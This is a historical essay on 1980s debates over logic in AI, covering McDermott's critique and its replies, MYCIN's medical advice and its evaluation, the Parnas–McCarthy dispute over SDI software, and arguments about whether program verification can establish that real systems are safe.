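Hayes followed his defence with the "Naive Physics Manifesto", which proposed writing down in logic what ordinary people know about the physical world, without first deciding how a program would use it. McDermott joined the effort, and Reichgelt (1987) lists him with Hayes and McCarthy among those who had held the logicist position. But in "A Critique of Pure Reason" (1987), McDermott concluded that the effort made sense only if a large part of thinking was deduction. Then one could write down the facts and leave the rest to the rules of logic. Otherwise, a program's conclusions would depend on its other procedures, and nobody could tell whether the facts were the right ones until somebody had written those procedures.

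McDermott thought that most everyday inference was not deductive. Someone who sees an empty soda cup may infer that somebody drank the soda, but the cup doesn't prove it, because the soda could have been poured down the sink. People also don't usually prove that their plans will work. He considered six defences of logic, including non-monotonic reasoning, which the Yale shooting problem had just shown to be harder than expected, and found them all inadequate. He regretted this conclusion because it seemed to leave researchers no choice but to start programming.

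The journal printed responses alongside McDermott's paper. In *On McDermott's First Critique*, Israel (1987) compared McDermott to a disillusioned Communist who becomes more fiercely anti-Communist than any conservative, but thought McDermott too reasonable to have gone quite that far against logic.

McCarthy wrote his own reply in October 1986, in the unpublished *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason*. He granted that the inference about the cup involves more than deduction, but insisted that deduction is an essential part of it. He thought that a person reasoning within a model of the situation does something "very like proving a plan will work", but that deciding the model fits the world well enough also takes other kinds of reasoning. This matches his earlier view of proofs about programs that act in the world.

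He also conceded that nobody had yet written down what people know independently of its use, and that even toy worlds of blocks still posed serious problems. He thought Hayes's manifesto was "on the wrong track", because its way of dividing up space and time made most everyday reasoning about physics needlessly cumbersome. But he called logic "the only game in town", and wrote that its critics could win only with a much better method that "isn't just logic in disguise". He bet that anyone who devised a formalism for general common sense, and wanted the knowledge in a communicable form, would end up reintroducing most of logic. Language models don't settle the bet, because nobody can read the knowledge in a model's numbers as they would read a list of sentences.

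Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, took a middle position. He agreed with McDermott, with whom he had devised a non-monotonic logic, that most reasoning is not deductive. Most of what follows from a set of beliefs is useless, so a reasoner has to choose which conclusions to draw, and the choice depends on its preferences. Two agents with the same beliefs could therefore be "either intelligent or stupid, competent or comatose". But Doyle thought McDermott gave up too quickly on specifying a machine before programming it. A specification can cover the machine's preferences and plans as well as its beliefs, and it need not require the machine to reason by deduction.

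### Nilsson and Birnbaum

Nilsson and Birnbaum both spoke at a workshop on the foundations of AI that MIT held in June 1987, and their papers appeared in the same journal issue in 1991. Nilsson's *Logic and Artificial Intelligence* (draft of October 1987) gives the example of a robot whose only rule is to paint green anything that its memory lists as a box. Its memory contains the sentences "all blue things are boxes" and "G17 is blue", but not "G17 is a box". The robot deduces the missing sentence and paints G17, so the designer doesn't have to foresee this particular case.

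Nilsson's main argument was that if machines can't store their knowledge as sentences, each task needs its own specialised program, and programmers have to express much of the same knowledge again in every one. "It's simply too much work!" he wrote. He admitted that generality makes a program slower, and expected efficient systems to compute many answers directly and use deduction mainly as a fallback.

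Birnbaum granted that the logicists had done a lot to establish declarative sentences in AI, and that such sentences are easier than anything else to reuse for new purposes. But he denied that anyone could write them without considering how they would be used. In 1969 Cordell Green had tested QA3, the first program to combine the situation calculus with a modern theorem prover. On harder problems, such as the Tower of Hanoi puzzle of moving a stack of discs between pegs, whether QA3 succeeded depended on how Green had phrased the axioms, even when the versions were logically equivalent. This shows that a programmer has to think about how a program will use its facts, but not that the facts change their meaning from one use to another.

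Nilsson and Birnbaum also disagreed about how practical logic was. Nilsson listed three substantial systems that relied on it, including KAMP, which generated English sentences. Birnbaum replied that KAMP was an experiment that handled a few interesting examples. He added that its creator reportedly joked that it was the slowest such program in existence.

One of their disagreements was about guarantees. A search for a proof in predicate logic may never end, so some programmers stopped it after a fixed time. The logician Hector Levesque dismissed such measures as "pseudo-solutions" because they could not guarantee the right answer. Birnbaum could not imagine why anyone expected a guarantee from an intelligent system, and asked whether Levesque thought that people always get the right answer. He also doubted that proofs about AI programs would be any more feasible or useful than proofs about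 other software. The comparison with people is reasonable if the aim is to imitate human intelligence. It is much less convincing for machines that could injure someone, which neither man was discussing, because we may want those machines to make fewer mistakes than a person would.

### Robots without descriptions

In "Intelligence without Representation", which appeared in the same 1991 issue, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, rejected deduction and also argued that a robot can do without a central description of the world. He built his robots in layers of simple circuits that ran from the sensors to the motors. The lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things, the next made it wander about, and a third sent it towards distant places. A higher layer could override a lower one, but the lower layers still worked if a higher one failed.

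Such a robot has no frame problem for the things it can sense. It doesn't have to infer that a chair is still where it was, because it can look. Looking doesn't help with things out of sight, or with actions whose bad effects come later. Nilsson accepted that reacting without reasoning is fast, but warned that "networks that do not reason may sometimes perish in the act".

In 1989 Brooks and Anita Flynn also proposed exploring planets with many small, cheap robots instead of one expensive machine, so that a mission could succeed even if some of them broke down. They called the paper "Fast, Cheap and Out of Control" because the robots would act without direction from the ground. This approach can make a mission reliable without proving anything about any single robot, but it suits only work in which a failed robot does no harm.

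### Status and money

Birnbaum thought the appeal of logic was partly social. He saw in it an "understandable longing for a technical basis" for AI, and connected it with a wider trend that his colleague Eugene Charniak called "mathism", which also included neural networks. Supporters of neural networks had energy functions and convergence theorems, much as the logicists had axioms and completeness theorems. Both groups looked for foundations outside AI, the logicists in mathematics and philosophy and the neural network supporters in physics and neurobiology. Birnbaum considered both movements partly a backlash against expert systems, which were programs built from human specialists' rules of thumb and had dominated the field for ten to fifteen years.

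Birnbaum thought this prestige was harmful because papers full of logic took so much effort to read that outsiders with useful objections stayed away. He quotes Kenneth Forbus, who worked on reasoning about physical systems, as complaining that mistakes usually take more work to find in axioms than in plain English. That is a problem for anyone who expects formal statement to expose errors, though a proof checker can help to find some of them, as it did with McCarthy's axioms about birds.

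This is an opponent's account, and it explains the fashion for logic better than it explains McCarthy's choice of it, which he made well before expert systems existed. In *Logic in Artificial Intelligence*, a draft of March 1987, McCarthy himself wrote that logic had gone in and out of favour and was popular again because of new discoveries and better computers and languages.

The evidence on funding doesn't clearly favour either side. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024) traces the American funding arrangement to an implicit contract after the Second World War, under which scientists set their own agenda and standards in return for technology and advice that the government considered vital. Such a contract lets researchers count either theorems or programs as progress. Birnbaum acknowledged money from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and the Air Force,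 and DARPA had also supported McCarthy's laboratory. In Britain, James Lighthill's 1973 report led the government to stop supporting AI at most universities, but he complained that no part of the field had had the impact its researchers had promised. Japan's government invested heavily in logic programming from 1982, in its Fifth Generation project, because it expected the approach to produce powerful computers.

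### A nuclear plant and its contradictory theories

Hayes, Nilsson and McCarthy did not argue in this dispute that logic would make machines safe. The one extended example about safety came from a critic, Carl Hewitt of MIT. *Metacritique of Mcdermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (Hewitt, 1986), a draft of December 1986, considered the statement that the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California would be safe on 1 July 1987. He argued that organisations rely on many small theories that contradict each other. In his example, the statement follows from one theory and its negation from another. Both deductions can be correct, and deduction can't settle which theory to believe.

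Hewitt still valued logic within each theory, for analysing how the plant might fail and with what consequences. He added that different people can check a proof at different times and places, which increases their confidence in it. But he thought people had to choose between theories by debate and negotiation, and keep a record of how they decided.

Nilsson's solution was to let a machine hold several theories and another theory about when to use each. But people who disagree about the plant may well also disagree about which theory to use.

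Simply combining the theories would be worse, because in ordinary logic a contradiction implies everything. "The plant is safe" implies "the plant is safe or the cooling pumps are running". If we add "the plant is not safe", it follows that the pumps are running, whether or not they are. Birnbaum objected that a single contradiction makes a machine's whole memory meaningless by the logicists' own account of meaning, since no state of affairs makes all its sentences true.

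According to Birnbaum, McCarthy answered at the workshop that one could add to every sentence the condition that nothing is abnormal, combine the theories, and use circumscription to minimise the abnormalities. For the plant, this removes the contradiction but leaves two minimal models. A different theory is the exception in each, so the machine can't conclude whether the plant is safe.

Birnbaum thought that with a large memory, nobody could even work out which models were left. The sentences would be consistent, but "we no longer know what in fact those beliefs say". He meant this as an objection to a theory of meaning. It is also a problem for safety, because to correct a machine's beliefs by reading them, people must be able to tell what the sentences imply together.

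## 1983 to 1985: medical advice and missile defence

Between 1983 and 1985, McCarthy wrote about two programs whose mistakes could kill someone. One recommended antibiotics, and the other, which nobody had built, was supposed to direct the defence of the United States against nuclear missiles. The researchers who argued about logic in those years had little to say about such programs.

### How MYCIN chose a drug

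MYCIN was an expert system that advised physicians on treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. Edward Shortliffe and his colleagues built it at Stanford in the 1970s. It asked about the patient's age and sex, symptoms, likely sites of infection and laboratory results, then recommended a course of antibiotics. The physician could answer only with single words or stock phrases, so the program did not have to understand ordinary English.

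MYCIN's medical knowledge consisted of several hundred if–then rules. According to one rule, if a bacterium is gram-negative (it doesn't hold a certain dye), rod-shaped and anaerobic (it grows without oxygen), then there is evidence of strength 0.6 that it is a *Bacteroides*. MYCIN's designers called this strength a "certainty factor". *Details of the Consultation System*, a chapter on how the program worked, gives its range as −1 (certainly false) to +1 (certainly true).

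MYCIN reasoned backwards from its goal. To identify a bacterium, it looked for rules that could name one, then tried to establish their conditions from other rules or the physician's answers. It gave each conclusion the certainty of the rule's weakest condition, multiplied by the strength of the rule. If the physician was sure of the dye test and the shape, but only 0.5 certain that the bacterium was anaerobic, a rule of strength 0.6 gave the conclusion "*Bacteroides*" a certainty of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If a second rule supported the same conclusion with 0.4, MYCIN added 40% of the remaining gap to certainty, which gave 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.58.

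McCarthy pointed out that these numbers are not probabilities, so 0.58 does not mean that the program would be right 58 times in 100. But MYCIN could show the physician the rules behind its advice. McCarthy counted this among MYCIN's main innovations because it let the physician decide whether to accept the advice.

### Two weeks of tetracycline

McCarthy discussed MYCIN in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984), the printed version of a lecture. He began with its ontology, the kinds of things its variables could stand for. This included bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not doctors, hospitals, illness or death. Patients were not really part of it either, because although MYCIN collected many facts about the current patient, it never compared one patient's infection with another's. It would therefore have been hard to modify MYCIN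 to learn from experience.

For a patient with cholera bacteria in his intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. Cholera kills by draining the body of fluid, sometimes within hours, and the essential treatment is to replace the fluid. McCarthy presumed that the tetracycline would kill the bacteria, but thought the patient would most likely die long before the two weeks were over.

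The cholera example is a little unfair, because MYCIN's designers built it for meningitis and infections of the blood, not intestinal infections. But it illustrates McCarthy's point that such programs are "brittle", meaning that they are hard to extend beyond what their designers had in mind and usually don't recognise their own limits. When someone entered a bacterium that was missing from MYCIN's list, such as the one that causes Legionnaires' disease, the program replied "unrecognized response". Cholera was on the list, so MYCIN gave an answer, without warning the physician that it left out the most important part of the treatment.

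Somebody could have added a rule about replacing fluids, but that would have fixed only this case. MYCIN had no general way to detect such an omission because it did not predict what its treatment would do. *Common Sense Knowledge*, a later part of the same lecture, points out that nobody could ask MYCIN, "What bad things might happen if I give this patient penicillin?" The doctors who supplied the rules had considered the effects of each treatment, but the rules contained only their conclusions.

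McCarthy's methods could not easily have filled the gap. In cholera, the drug kills the bacteria while the patient is losing fluid, and his notation for actions could not conveniently describe two processes happening at once. Circumscription might have made things worse, since a program with no facts about fluid loss could have concluded that nothing would prevent the drug from curing the patient.

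McCarthy was not sure that MYCIN needed common sense, however. When asked after the lecture, he said that the physician was supposed to supply it and that it was unclear whether the program needed it too. He thought MYCIN did reasonably well without any, as long as its user had some and understood the program's limits. A physician would presumably know that the diarrhoea needed treatment and look elsewhere for how to treat it. When McCarthy asked specialists whether MYCIN could be sold to doctors for their microcomputers, some said yes, if someone kept it up to date. Others said it was nowhere near usable because it could not recognise its own limitations. He suspected that this second view came partly from programmers' habit of assuming that their users are idiots.

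### Ten cases of meningitis

In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) tested the program on the kind of case it was built for. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked picked ten difficult cases of meningitis from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five infectious disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a computer program.

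| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases acceptable to most raters, out of 10 | Cases where treatment missed a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
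| Faculty specialist 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN got the highest rating, against an average of 55.5% for the five faculty specialists. It beat the best of them by only two ratings out of 80, so the study shows it was about as good as the specialists, not better. The ratings also show how much experts disagreed. In the three cases where most of the raters did not approve MYCIN's prescription, it had prescribed penicillin alone and many of them wanted a second drug. Like MYCIN, the hospital's own physicians never missed a treatable infection, but in six cases they prescribed two or three drugs where one or none would have been enough.

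These results are compatible with McCarthy's criticism. Every patient in the study had meningitis, so no case tested whether MYCIN would notice that a problem lay outside its field. People had also prepared the summaries, and the raters judged prescriptions, not what happened to patients. The study is good evidence that a program can match specialists inside a narrow field without any concept of death, but not of how the program would handle cases at the edge of that field, such as the cholera patient.

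### A defence that nobody could rehearse

In August 1985 a reader named Art Smith asked who would take the blame if a medical program's advice led to a wrong diagnosis. His question appeared in *Forum on Risks to the Public in Computer Systems* (Neumann, 1985), an electronic newsletter moderated by Peter Neumann of SRI. Much of the same issue was about a missile defence system that would leave people hardly any time to correct its mistakes.

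In March 1983 President Reagan asked scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) or "Star Wars", aimed to build a network of sensors and weapons that would detect a Soviet attack, tell warheads from decoys and destroy the warheads in flight. Computers would have to coordinate all of this. *"Star Wars" Revisited* (Bowyer, 2002) describes a scenario with tens of thousands of warheads and hundreds of thousands of decoys.

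David Parnas, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, was one of nine scientists on a panel that advised the programme on computing. He resigned on 28 June 1985, and the *New York Times* reported it two weeks later under the headline *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (Mohr, 1985). Parnas had spent more than eight years on software for military aircraft and did not object to military work in general. He submitted his resignation with eight short essays, which appeared together as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985).

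He argued that nobody could justifiably trust the software, for several reasons:

- Programmers would have to make assumptions about enemy missiles and decoys, and the enemy could change these on the day of the attack.
- Nobody could test the whole system under realistic conditions before it was needed.
- Military software usually becomes reliable through repairs in the field. Programmers had flown out to Navy ships by helicopter, and had left debugging notes on the walls of computer trucks in Vietnam. A nuclear attack would be over too soon for that.
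- The system would have to keep working, and meet strict deadlines, after the enemy had destroyed an unpredictable part of it.

Parnas devoted one essay to program verification. The proofs he had seen were for programs of well under 500 lines that did simple mathematical tasks. People publish wrong proofs even in pure mathematics, and he expected a huge proof that nobody but its author had read to be unreliable. In 20 years he had seen only one attempt to prove that a program would still give the right answer after a hardware failure, and its assumptions were extremely unrealistic. Above all, there was no specification to prove the SDI software against, and any specification somebody wrote might be wrong or incomplete. He said he did "not know what such a proof would mean" if he had one.

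Parnas expected even less from artificial intelligence. He wrote that the rules learned from studying experts are "inconsistent, incomplete, and inaccurate", and that programmers keep adding new ones for cases the old ones miss, until nobody can predict when the program will fail. The cholera example fits this description. MYCIN's designers at least had experts to learn from, but Parnas doubted that anyone could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight.

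### McCarthy's statements

McCarthy saved a copy of the newspaper report and began drafting replies within weeks. In his notes of 28 July, *Computing for SDI* (McCarthy, 1985), he wrote that no law of computer science prevents anyone from verifying even the most complex programs. He thought proofs would be "especially important" for SDI because its programs would have to cope with uncertainty about the physical environment and the enemy's weapons. Writing such proofs would require a program that simulated the environment and could interact with the defence software.

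*Statement on SDI* (McCarthy, 1985), a draft dated 7 August, responds to a report in the magazine *Science* that Parnas thought SDI's goal unattainable because of "inherent limitations in software reliability". McCarthy saw no basis in computer science for this claim. He argued that some large software projects had failed but others had succeeded, including AT&T's telephone switching program, which he put at nearly 50 million lines. Where ordinary debugging was too expensive or dangerous, he pointed to mathematical methods and simulations "whose possibilities have not been fully explored". He accused his colleagues of exaggerating the relevance of their expertise to support a political cause.

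Parnas replied after Neumann sent him a similar message that McCarthy had posted on a Stanford bulletin board. In it, McCarthy admitted that he was unfamiliar with the software engineering literature. Parnas called it a "classic error" to criticise something one has not read. He had claimed only that nobody could know with confidence that the program met its specification, or that the specification was the right one. He described this as "much weaker and safer" than claiming that the program could not be written, which he had never done.

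In September Neumann published a fuller statement by McCarthy, who now gave his opinion of SDI itself: "If it can be done, it should." He believed that if the physics allowed a good defence, people could write and verify the programs, though with difficulty. He thought computer-checked proofs would "probably play some role", along with concentrating on the most serious possible bugs and having many people go over the critical parts.

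McCarthy had written a second draft, *Statement on SDI*, by 24 December. *Statement on SDI* accuses the critics of "wishful thinking" and proposes measuring what share of the failures, delays and extra costs of earlier large systems had come from software. McCarthy knew of no such survey, so he offered his impressions from newspapers. Hardware seemed to cause nearly all the trouble, which suggested to him that there would be money to spare for extra work on the software.

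### Testing the two arguments

McCarthy was right that no theorem, including those of Turing and Rice, ruled out the SDI software or a proof that it was correct. This answers the claim in *Science* but not Parnas's. Peter Karp of Stanford pointed out on the same bulletin board that people might be unable to produce such a proof even though nobody had shown it to be impossible. How likely people are to get the software right is therefore a matter of judgement, and experience with large systems is relevant to it.

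The AT&T example is also weak. In a letter drafted on 31 July 1985, McCarthy stressed that the telephone program had worked from the moment AT&T turned it on. Yet he had argued for proofs because successful runs don't show that a program is correct. Telephone callers also don't try to defeat the network. Bowyer compared six kinds of complex system and found that telephone switching shared with missile defence only the need to respond fast and, in part, the need to coordinate many computers. In January 1990 an error in new software made AT&T's long-distance switches reset one another repeatedly for nine hours, and about half the calls failed.

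One fault can disable many parts of a missile defence in the same way. Martin Moore, who had written software for destroying errant rockets at Cape Canaveral, worked out an example for Neumann's newsletter with 100 defence platforms and an enemy trick that fools one of them and has a 70% chance of fooling each of the others. The chance that at least 35 platforms respond correctly is then only about 15%. Spare platforms protect well against independent failures but much less well against a shared mistake.

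Simulation and proof do not avoid this problem. McCarthy claimed that simulated battles could be more demanding than a real one, which may be true of the number of missiles. But if the people who write the simulation don't think of a kind of decoy, the software can pass every simulated battle and still fail against it. A proof, too, covers only attacks that fit its premises, as McCarthy had recognised in his 1975 draft on anti-missile programs. The statements of 1985 mention the need for a simulated environment, but not how anyone would know it was accurate.

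The difficulty came up again years later. According to Bowyer, a review team examined the contractor TRW's software for telling warheads from decoys after a former employee alleged fraud. The team found the programs "well designed" and said they worked properly as long as the Pentagon's information about the enemy's warheads and decoys was correct.

Parnas's argument has weaknesses too. He wrote that nobody had ever installed a large system without extensive realistic testing, but Moore replied that some critical systems never get a full test. One was Moore's own software for Cape Canaveral, which could be fully tested only by blowing up a rocket on purpose. It was still easier to trust than SDI, which would face an enemy trying to deceive it. Parnas also thought it inconceivable that anyone could convincingly prove even a small portion of the SDI software correct. This was too strong, because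 a small portion could be just the rules by which computers exchange messages, and he acknowledged that researchers were working on proofs of that kind. His objection about size has lost much of its force as proofs have grown longer and machines have come to check them, but his objection about specifications has not.

His case also depends on the scale of the attack. Bowyer found the argument essentially correct and thought its opponents on the SDI panel had not refuted it. But his students tended to accept it for a Soviet attack while still believing that a defence against a handful of missiles was possible. According to Bowyer, this is because designers can build in a large safety margin against a small attack, so the system may work even if some of it fails.

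### How much confidence is enough

The two men also had different standards for success. Reagan wanted to make nuclear weapons obsolete, and Parnas thought that a country could give up its own missiles only if it trusted the defence completely. In *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software* (Parnas, 1986), he concluded that an untrustworthy system "will not allow us to abandon deterrence". McCarthy was content with partial protection. In a letter to the *Stanford Daily* (McCarthy, 1987), he argued that any bugs left after thorough testing would probably not show up in a single attack, and that no strategy offers perfect safety. The first claim depends on the attack resembling the tests, and an enemy would have good reason to make it different.

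McCarthy relied on Parnas's main point when he answered some critics' fear that the Soviet Union would attack before the United States could finish the system. *Statement on SDI for RISKS* (McCarthy, 1985), the text that Neumann published, argues that even if SDI worked very well, perhaps "no-one will be able to be sure that it is that good", so the Soviets would have less reason to strike first. If nobody can be sure, a partial defence may still make an attacker hesitate, but disarming because of it would be reckless.

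Parnas and McCarthy both valued formal methods. Since 1977 Parnas had been rebuilding a Navy program with precise mathematical specifications, as a demonstration for other programmers. He found that these methods reduced errors but didn't eliminate them, and that they worked best when people had built similar systems before. Nobody had built anything like SDI, so he concluded that it should not go ahead. McCarthy had written in 1983 that the main goals of program verification were still in the future. In 1985 he cited verification as a reason to expect success with SDI's software, one of the largest programs anyone had proposed. He did not treat the lack of a proof as a reason to hold a system back in either case.

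In August 1985 McCarthy complained that Neumann's newsletter considered the dangers of using computers but ignored the dangers of not using them, and he offered to bet a substantial sum that such dangers existed. Neumann agreed that inaction can be risky. His own issue began with the deaths of three lobstermen in a storm that the National Weather Service failed to predict, after its parent agency left a weather buoy unrepaired for three months.

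By December 1987 McCarthy's position was more modest. In his notes for *sdi debate* (McCarthy, 1987), he wrote that SDI needed neither artificial intelligence nor automatic verification, although both might help, and advised the country to "do the research and see if there is something worth deploying". Parnas had already rejected that compromise in the last of his essays. Some colleagues had told him privately that the software was impossible but that the money would pay for good research, and he asked whether it was honest to take the money when the public was paying for a defence.

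## 1979 to 2001: whether a proof can show that a running system is safe

Parnas's objections in 1985 were mostly about one enormous system, but the American computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had already attacked program verification in general. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), they argued that even a finished proof would give nobody good reason to trust a program.

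### Proofs that nobody reads

They began with mathematics. Mathematicians rarely write out a full formal deduction, and a published proof is only one step towards belief. Its author explains it to colleagues, circulates a draft and sends it to a journal. Readers who find it interesting restate it, generalise it and use it in other proofs, and they come to trust a theorem that survives all this. Mathematicians also find mistakes this way. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map was accepted for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. In a more recent case, an American and a Japanese group of topologists reached contradictory results by long calculations. They exchanged proofs, but neither could find an error in the other's. Opinion turned against the Japanese result only when a third group confirmed the American one.

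De Millo and colleagues argued that a proof about a program could never go through this process, because nobody would read it. They imagined a programmer who feeds a 300-line program into a verifier and gets back 20,000 lines of proof and the message "VERIFIED". McCarthy had thought it an advantage that a programmer's reasons are "never deep". De Millo and colleagues agreed that such proofs are long but shallow, but said "that's what's wrong with them". Some supporters of verification were willing to reserve it for air-traffic control, missiles and space flight, where mistakes do the most harm. De Millo and colleagues replied that an unreadable proof is worthless however much depends on it.

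This part of De Millo and colleagues' argument is weak because it doesn't separate finding a proof from checking one. They thought a fully automatic verifier was out of the question, and that trusting one would be blind faith. But a small kernel like the one in Edinburgh LCF can check 20,000 dull lines of proof without having to find the proof. People then have to read and criticise only the kernel, and they have more reason to do so than with any single proof, because every proof depends on it. De Millo and colleagues also predicted that a verifier would never report "VERIFIED" for a real program, which turned out to be wrong when the C compiler CompCert was verified.

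Their other objections have lasted better:

- People's requirements start out informal, so somebody has to translate them into a formal specification, and no proof can confirm that the translation is right.
- Specifications of real systems are long and change constantly. The payroll of the French national railway used more than 3,000 pay rates. A proof about one version of a program may be no help with the next.
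- Designers who believe that a system cannot fail tend to leave out its safeguards, so when it does fail, it fails badly. The paper calls this the "Titanic effect". The designers of Euclid, a programming language meant for verification, had made no special provision for handling errors while a program runs, because they expected every Euclid program to be verified.

The last of these is directly about safety. A programmer who sees "VERIFIED" still doesn't know the limits within which the program will work, or what it will do beyond them. That is a good reason to keep the safeguards in a verified system, but not to skip the proof.

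Leslie Lamport, who worked on proofs about parallel programs, wrote to the journal in response. In a later note on his *Letter to the Editor*, he credits the paper with "some excellent observations" but complains that it contrasted a reasonable kind of engineering with a view of verification held only by its most naive supporters, though he admits there were quite a few of them.

In *Expanding the Role of Verification in Computer Science Education*, a draft from July 1978, McCarthy wanted computers to check proofs and to generate as much of each one as possible. De Millo and colleagues thought that teaching verification to beginners made as much sense as teaching open-heart surgery in an introductory biology course. In his 1985 draft *Debug Proofs Instead of Programs*, McCarthy wrote that his idea needed some refinement and a defence against their attack, but the draft ends before he gives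 either.

### Fetzer and the physical machine

The philosopher James Fetzer went further in his 1988 article *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, which distinguished algorithms from programs. An algorithm is a logical structure, so one can prove things about it. A program, as Fetzer used the word, is a causal model of that structure, and what happens when a machine runs it depends on physics. He concluded that verification could not even in theory be a "completely reliable method for guaranteeing program performance".

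A faulty memory chip, for example, can make a proved program display the wrong answer. Few people who worked on verification would have denied this, and Hoare had made an exception for "the reliability of the electronics" in 1969. *Editorial Process Verification*, an angry letter to the journal, accused Fetzer of wrongly asserting that verification was meant to guarantee correctness absolutely. In *Fetzer*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2019) takes him to have claimed that verification is impossible, and offers a very short refutation. If the specification is a statement that is always true, one can prove in a single step that any program meets it. This refutes the claim as Ladkin states it, but such a specification does not help make a machine safe.

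Clayton's *Tale of leaky data, bugs and spooks* gives a programmer's view of the two attacks. He thinks the 1979 paper "still rings true", while Fetzer's reminds him of "philosophers dancing on pinheads". Fetzer's logical point is correct, but it applies equally to an engineer's calculation that a bridge will stand. The point matters mainly when somebody sells a machine as proved correct.

### Five ways a verified program can fail

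McCarthy answered both papers in September 1989, in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, a draft whose title echoes Fetzer's. He asked how sure one can be that a verified program is correct, and listed five things that can still go wrong:

1. The machine may break down. McCarthy remarked that we would be much better off if this were the usual reason for programs to fail.
2. The manual may describe the machine incorrectly. People can also verify that the hardware design matches the machine's instructions.
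3. The compiler may be wrong. Even if somebody has verified it, the first two problems apply to the machine that runs it.
4. The proof checker may be faulty.
5. The formal specification may not describe what the customer wanted.

The fourth item seems to lead to an endless series of checkers that check other checkers. McCarthy had two replies. The first was that a checker is a single program, so if many people use it, it deserves a great deal of human effort. The second was that a checker can check a proof of its own correctness. He admitted that this isn't conclusive in principle, but thought a bug was unlikely to take exactly the form that would make the checker accept a false proof of its own correctness. The first reply is stronger. Checking the proof with a second checker, written by other people, would give better evidence than having the first checker check itself.

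For the fifth problem, he recommended redundant specifications, which state the same requirement in more than one way. Suppose somebody specifies the larger-of-two program but forgets to say that the result must equal one of the inputs. If they also write that the result for 3 and 5 must be 5, they will find that this doesn't follow from the rest and notice the gap. Redundancy won't help if they misunderstood what the customer wanted.

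Fetzer's objection covers the first item and perhaps the second. The informal step that De Millo and colleagues described is the fifth. McCarthy therefore accepted much of what his critics said about the limits of proof, but he rejected their conclusions. He complained that both papers relied on general philosophy and sociology rather than a close study of the work they criticised. He considered verification a branch of applied mathematics and thought machine-checked proofs could already "greatly increase confidence" in a system. He also predicted that many contracts would one day require formal verification of at least part of a program's specification.

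After nearly 30 years, few companies used verification. McCarthy saw no reason to give up, since other scientific and engineering problems had taken longer. He compared Fetzer's article to a hypothetical one dismissing airplanes as toys because they couldn't cross the Atlantic 30 years after the Wright brothers' first flight. The comparison is weak because airplanes had crossed the Atlantic by then. McCarthy had some evidence of progress. He wrote that for some Lisp programs, a checkable proof was no harder to write than the program. But his draft has no text under the heading "What is the state of the art?"

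### What a program does and what it brings about

None of the five items mentions pilots, patients or missiles. For programs that deal with the outside world, McCarthy borrowed a distinction from the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle, who had studied what people do by speaking. Ordering someone to leave is an illocutionary act, which depends on what the speaker says, while getting him to leave is a perlocutionary act, which depends on the effect.

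McCarthy applied this to a program that handles landings at an airport. It can detect four things:

- a pilot's request to land
- whether an airplane has landed and cleared the runway
- whether an airplane is too close to the one ahead
- whether a pilot has properly acknowledged an instruction

It can take three actions: tell a pilot that he is cleared to land, tell him to follow a particular airplane, or tell him to slow down.

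An illocutionary specification covers only the program's inputs, outputs and internal data. McCarthy's main requirement was that the program should clear an airplane to land only after the previous one has landed and left the runway. The perlocutionary specification is that "the airplanes land safely". Getting from the first to the second requires assumptions about the world, of which he named five: the sensors correctly detect where the airplanes are, communication succeeds, the pilots obey, the airplanes function properly, and all airplanes use the system.

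McCarthy stated all this only in words. The table formalizes one part, the requirement that two airplanes are never on the runway together. It treats each landing as a separate airplane and assumes the program clears airplanes one at a time.

| | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Illocutionary specification | Before the program clears x, it has received a report that every airplane y it cleared earlier is off the runway. | clear(y, s) ∧ clear(x, t) ∧ s < t → reported(y, t) |
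| Assumption about sensors | If a report by time t puts y off the runway, y is not on it at t or later. | reported(y, t) ∧ t ≤ u → ¬on(y, u) |
| Assumption about pilots and airplanes | An airplane is on the runway only if the program has cleared it. | on(x, u) → clear(x, t) for some t ≤ u |
| Perlocutionary specification | Two airplanes are never on the runway at the same time. | x ≠ y → ¬(on(x, u) ∧ on(y, u)) |

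The last row follows from the first three:

1. Suppose that x and y are both on the runway at time u.
2. By the assumption about pilots and airplanes, the program cleared both of them by then. Say that it cleared y first and x at time t.
3. By the illocutionary specification, it had received a report by time t that y was off the runway.
4. By the assumption about sensors, y was not on the runway at t or later, so y was not there at u. This contradicts step 1.

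One can prove the first row from the program's text and the rules of the programming language, but not the two assumptions. If a sensor reports that the runway is empty while an airplane's tail is still over it, the program can meet its illocutionary specification and still cause a collision. The assumption about pilots and airplanes is even less reliable. It fails if a pilot mistakes another's clearance for his own, an engine stops on the approach, or a small plane without a radio comes in to land. The assumptions are least likely to hold in emergencies, when people most need the system to be safe.

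The specification in the table is also incomplete. A program that never cleared anyone to land would satisfy it, and the airplanes would circle until they ran out of fuel. "Land safely" requires the airplanes to land, so the program must also clear every pilot within some time limit after the pilot asks. A proof of safety then needs further assumptions about fuel.

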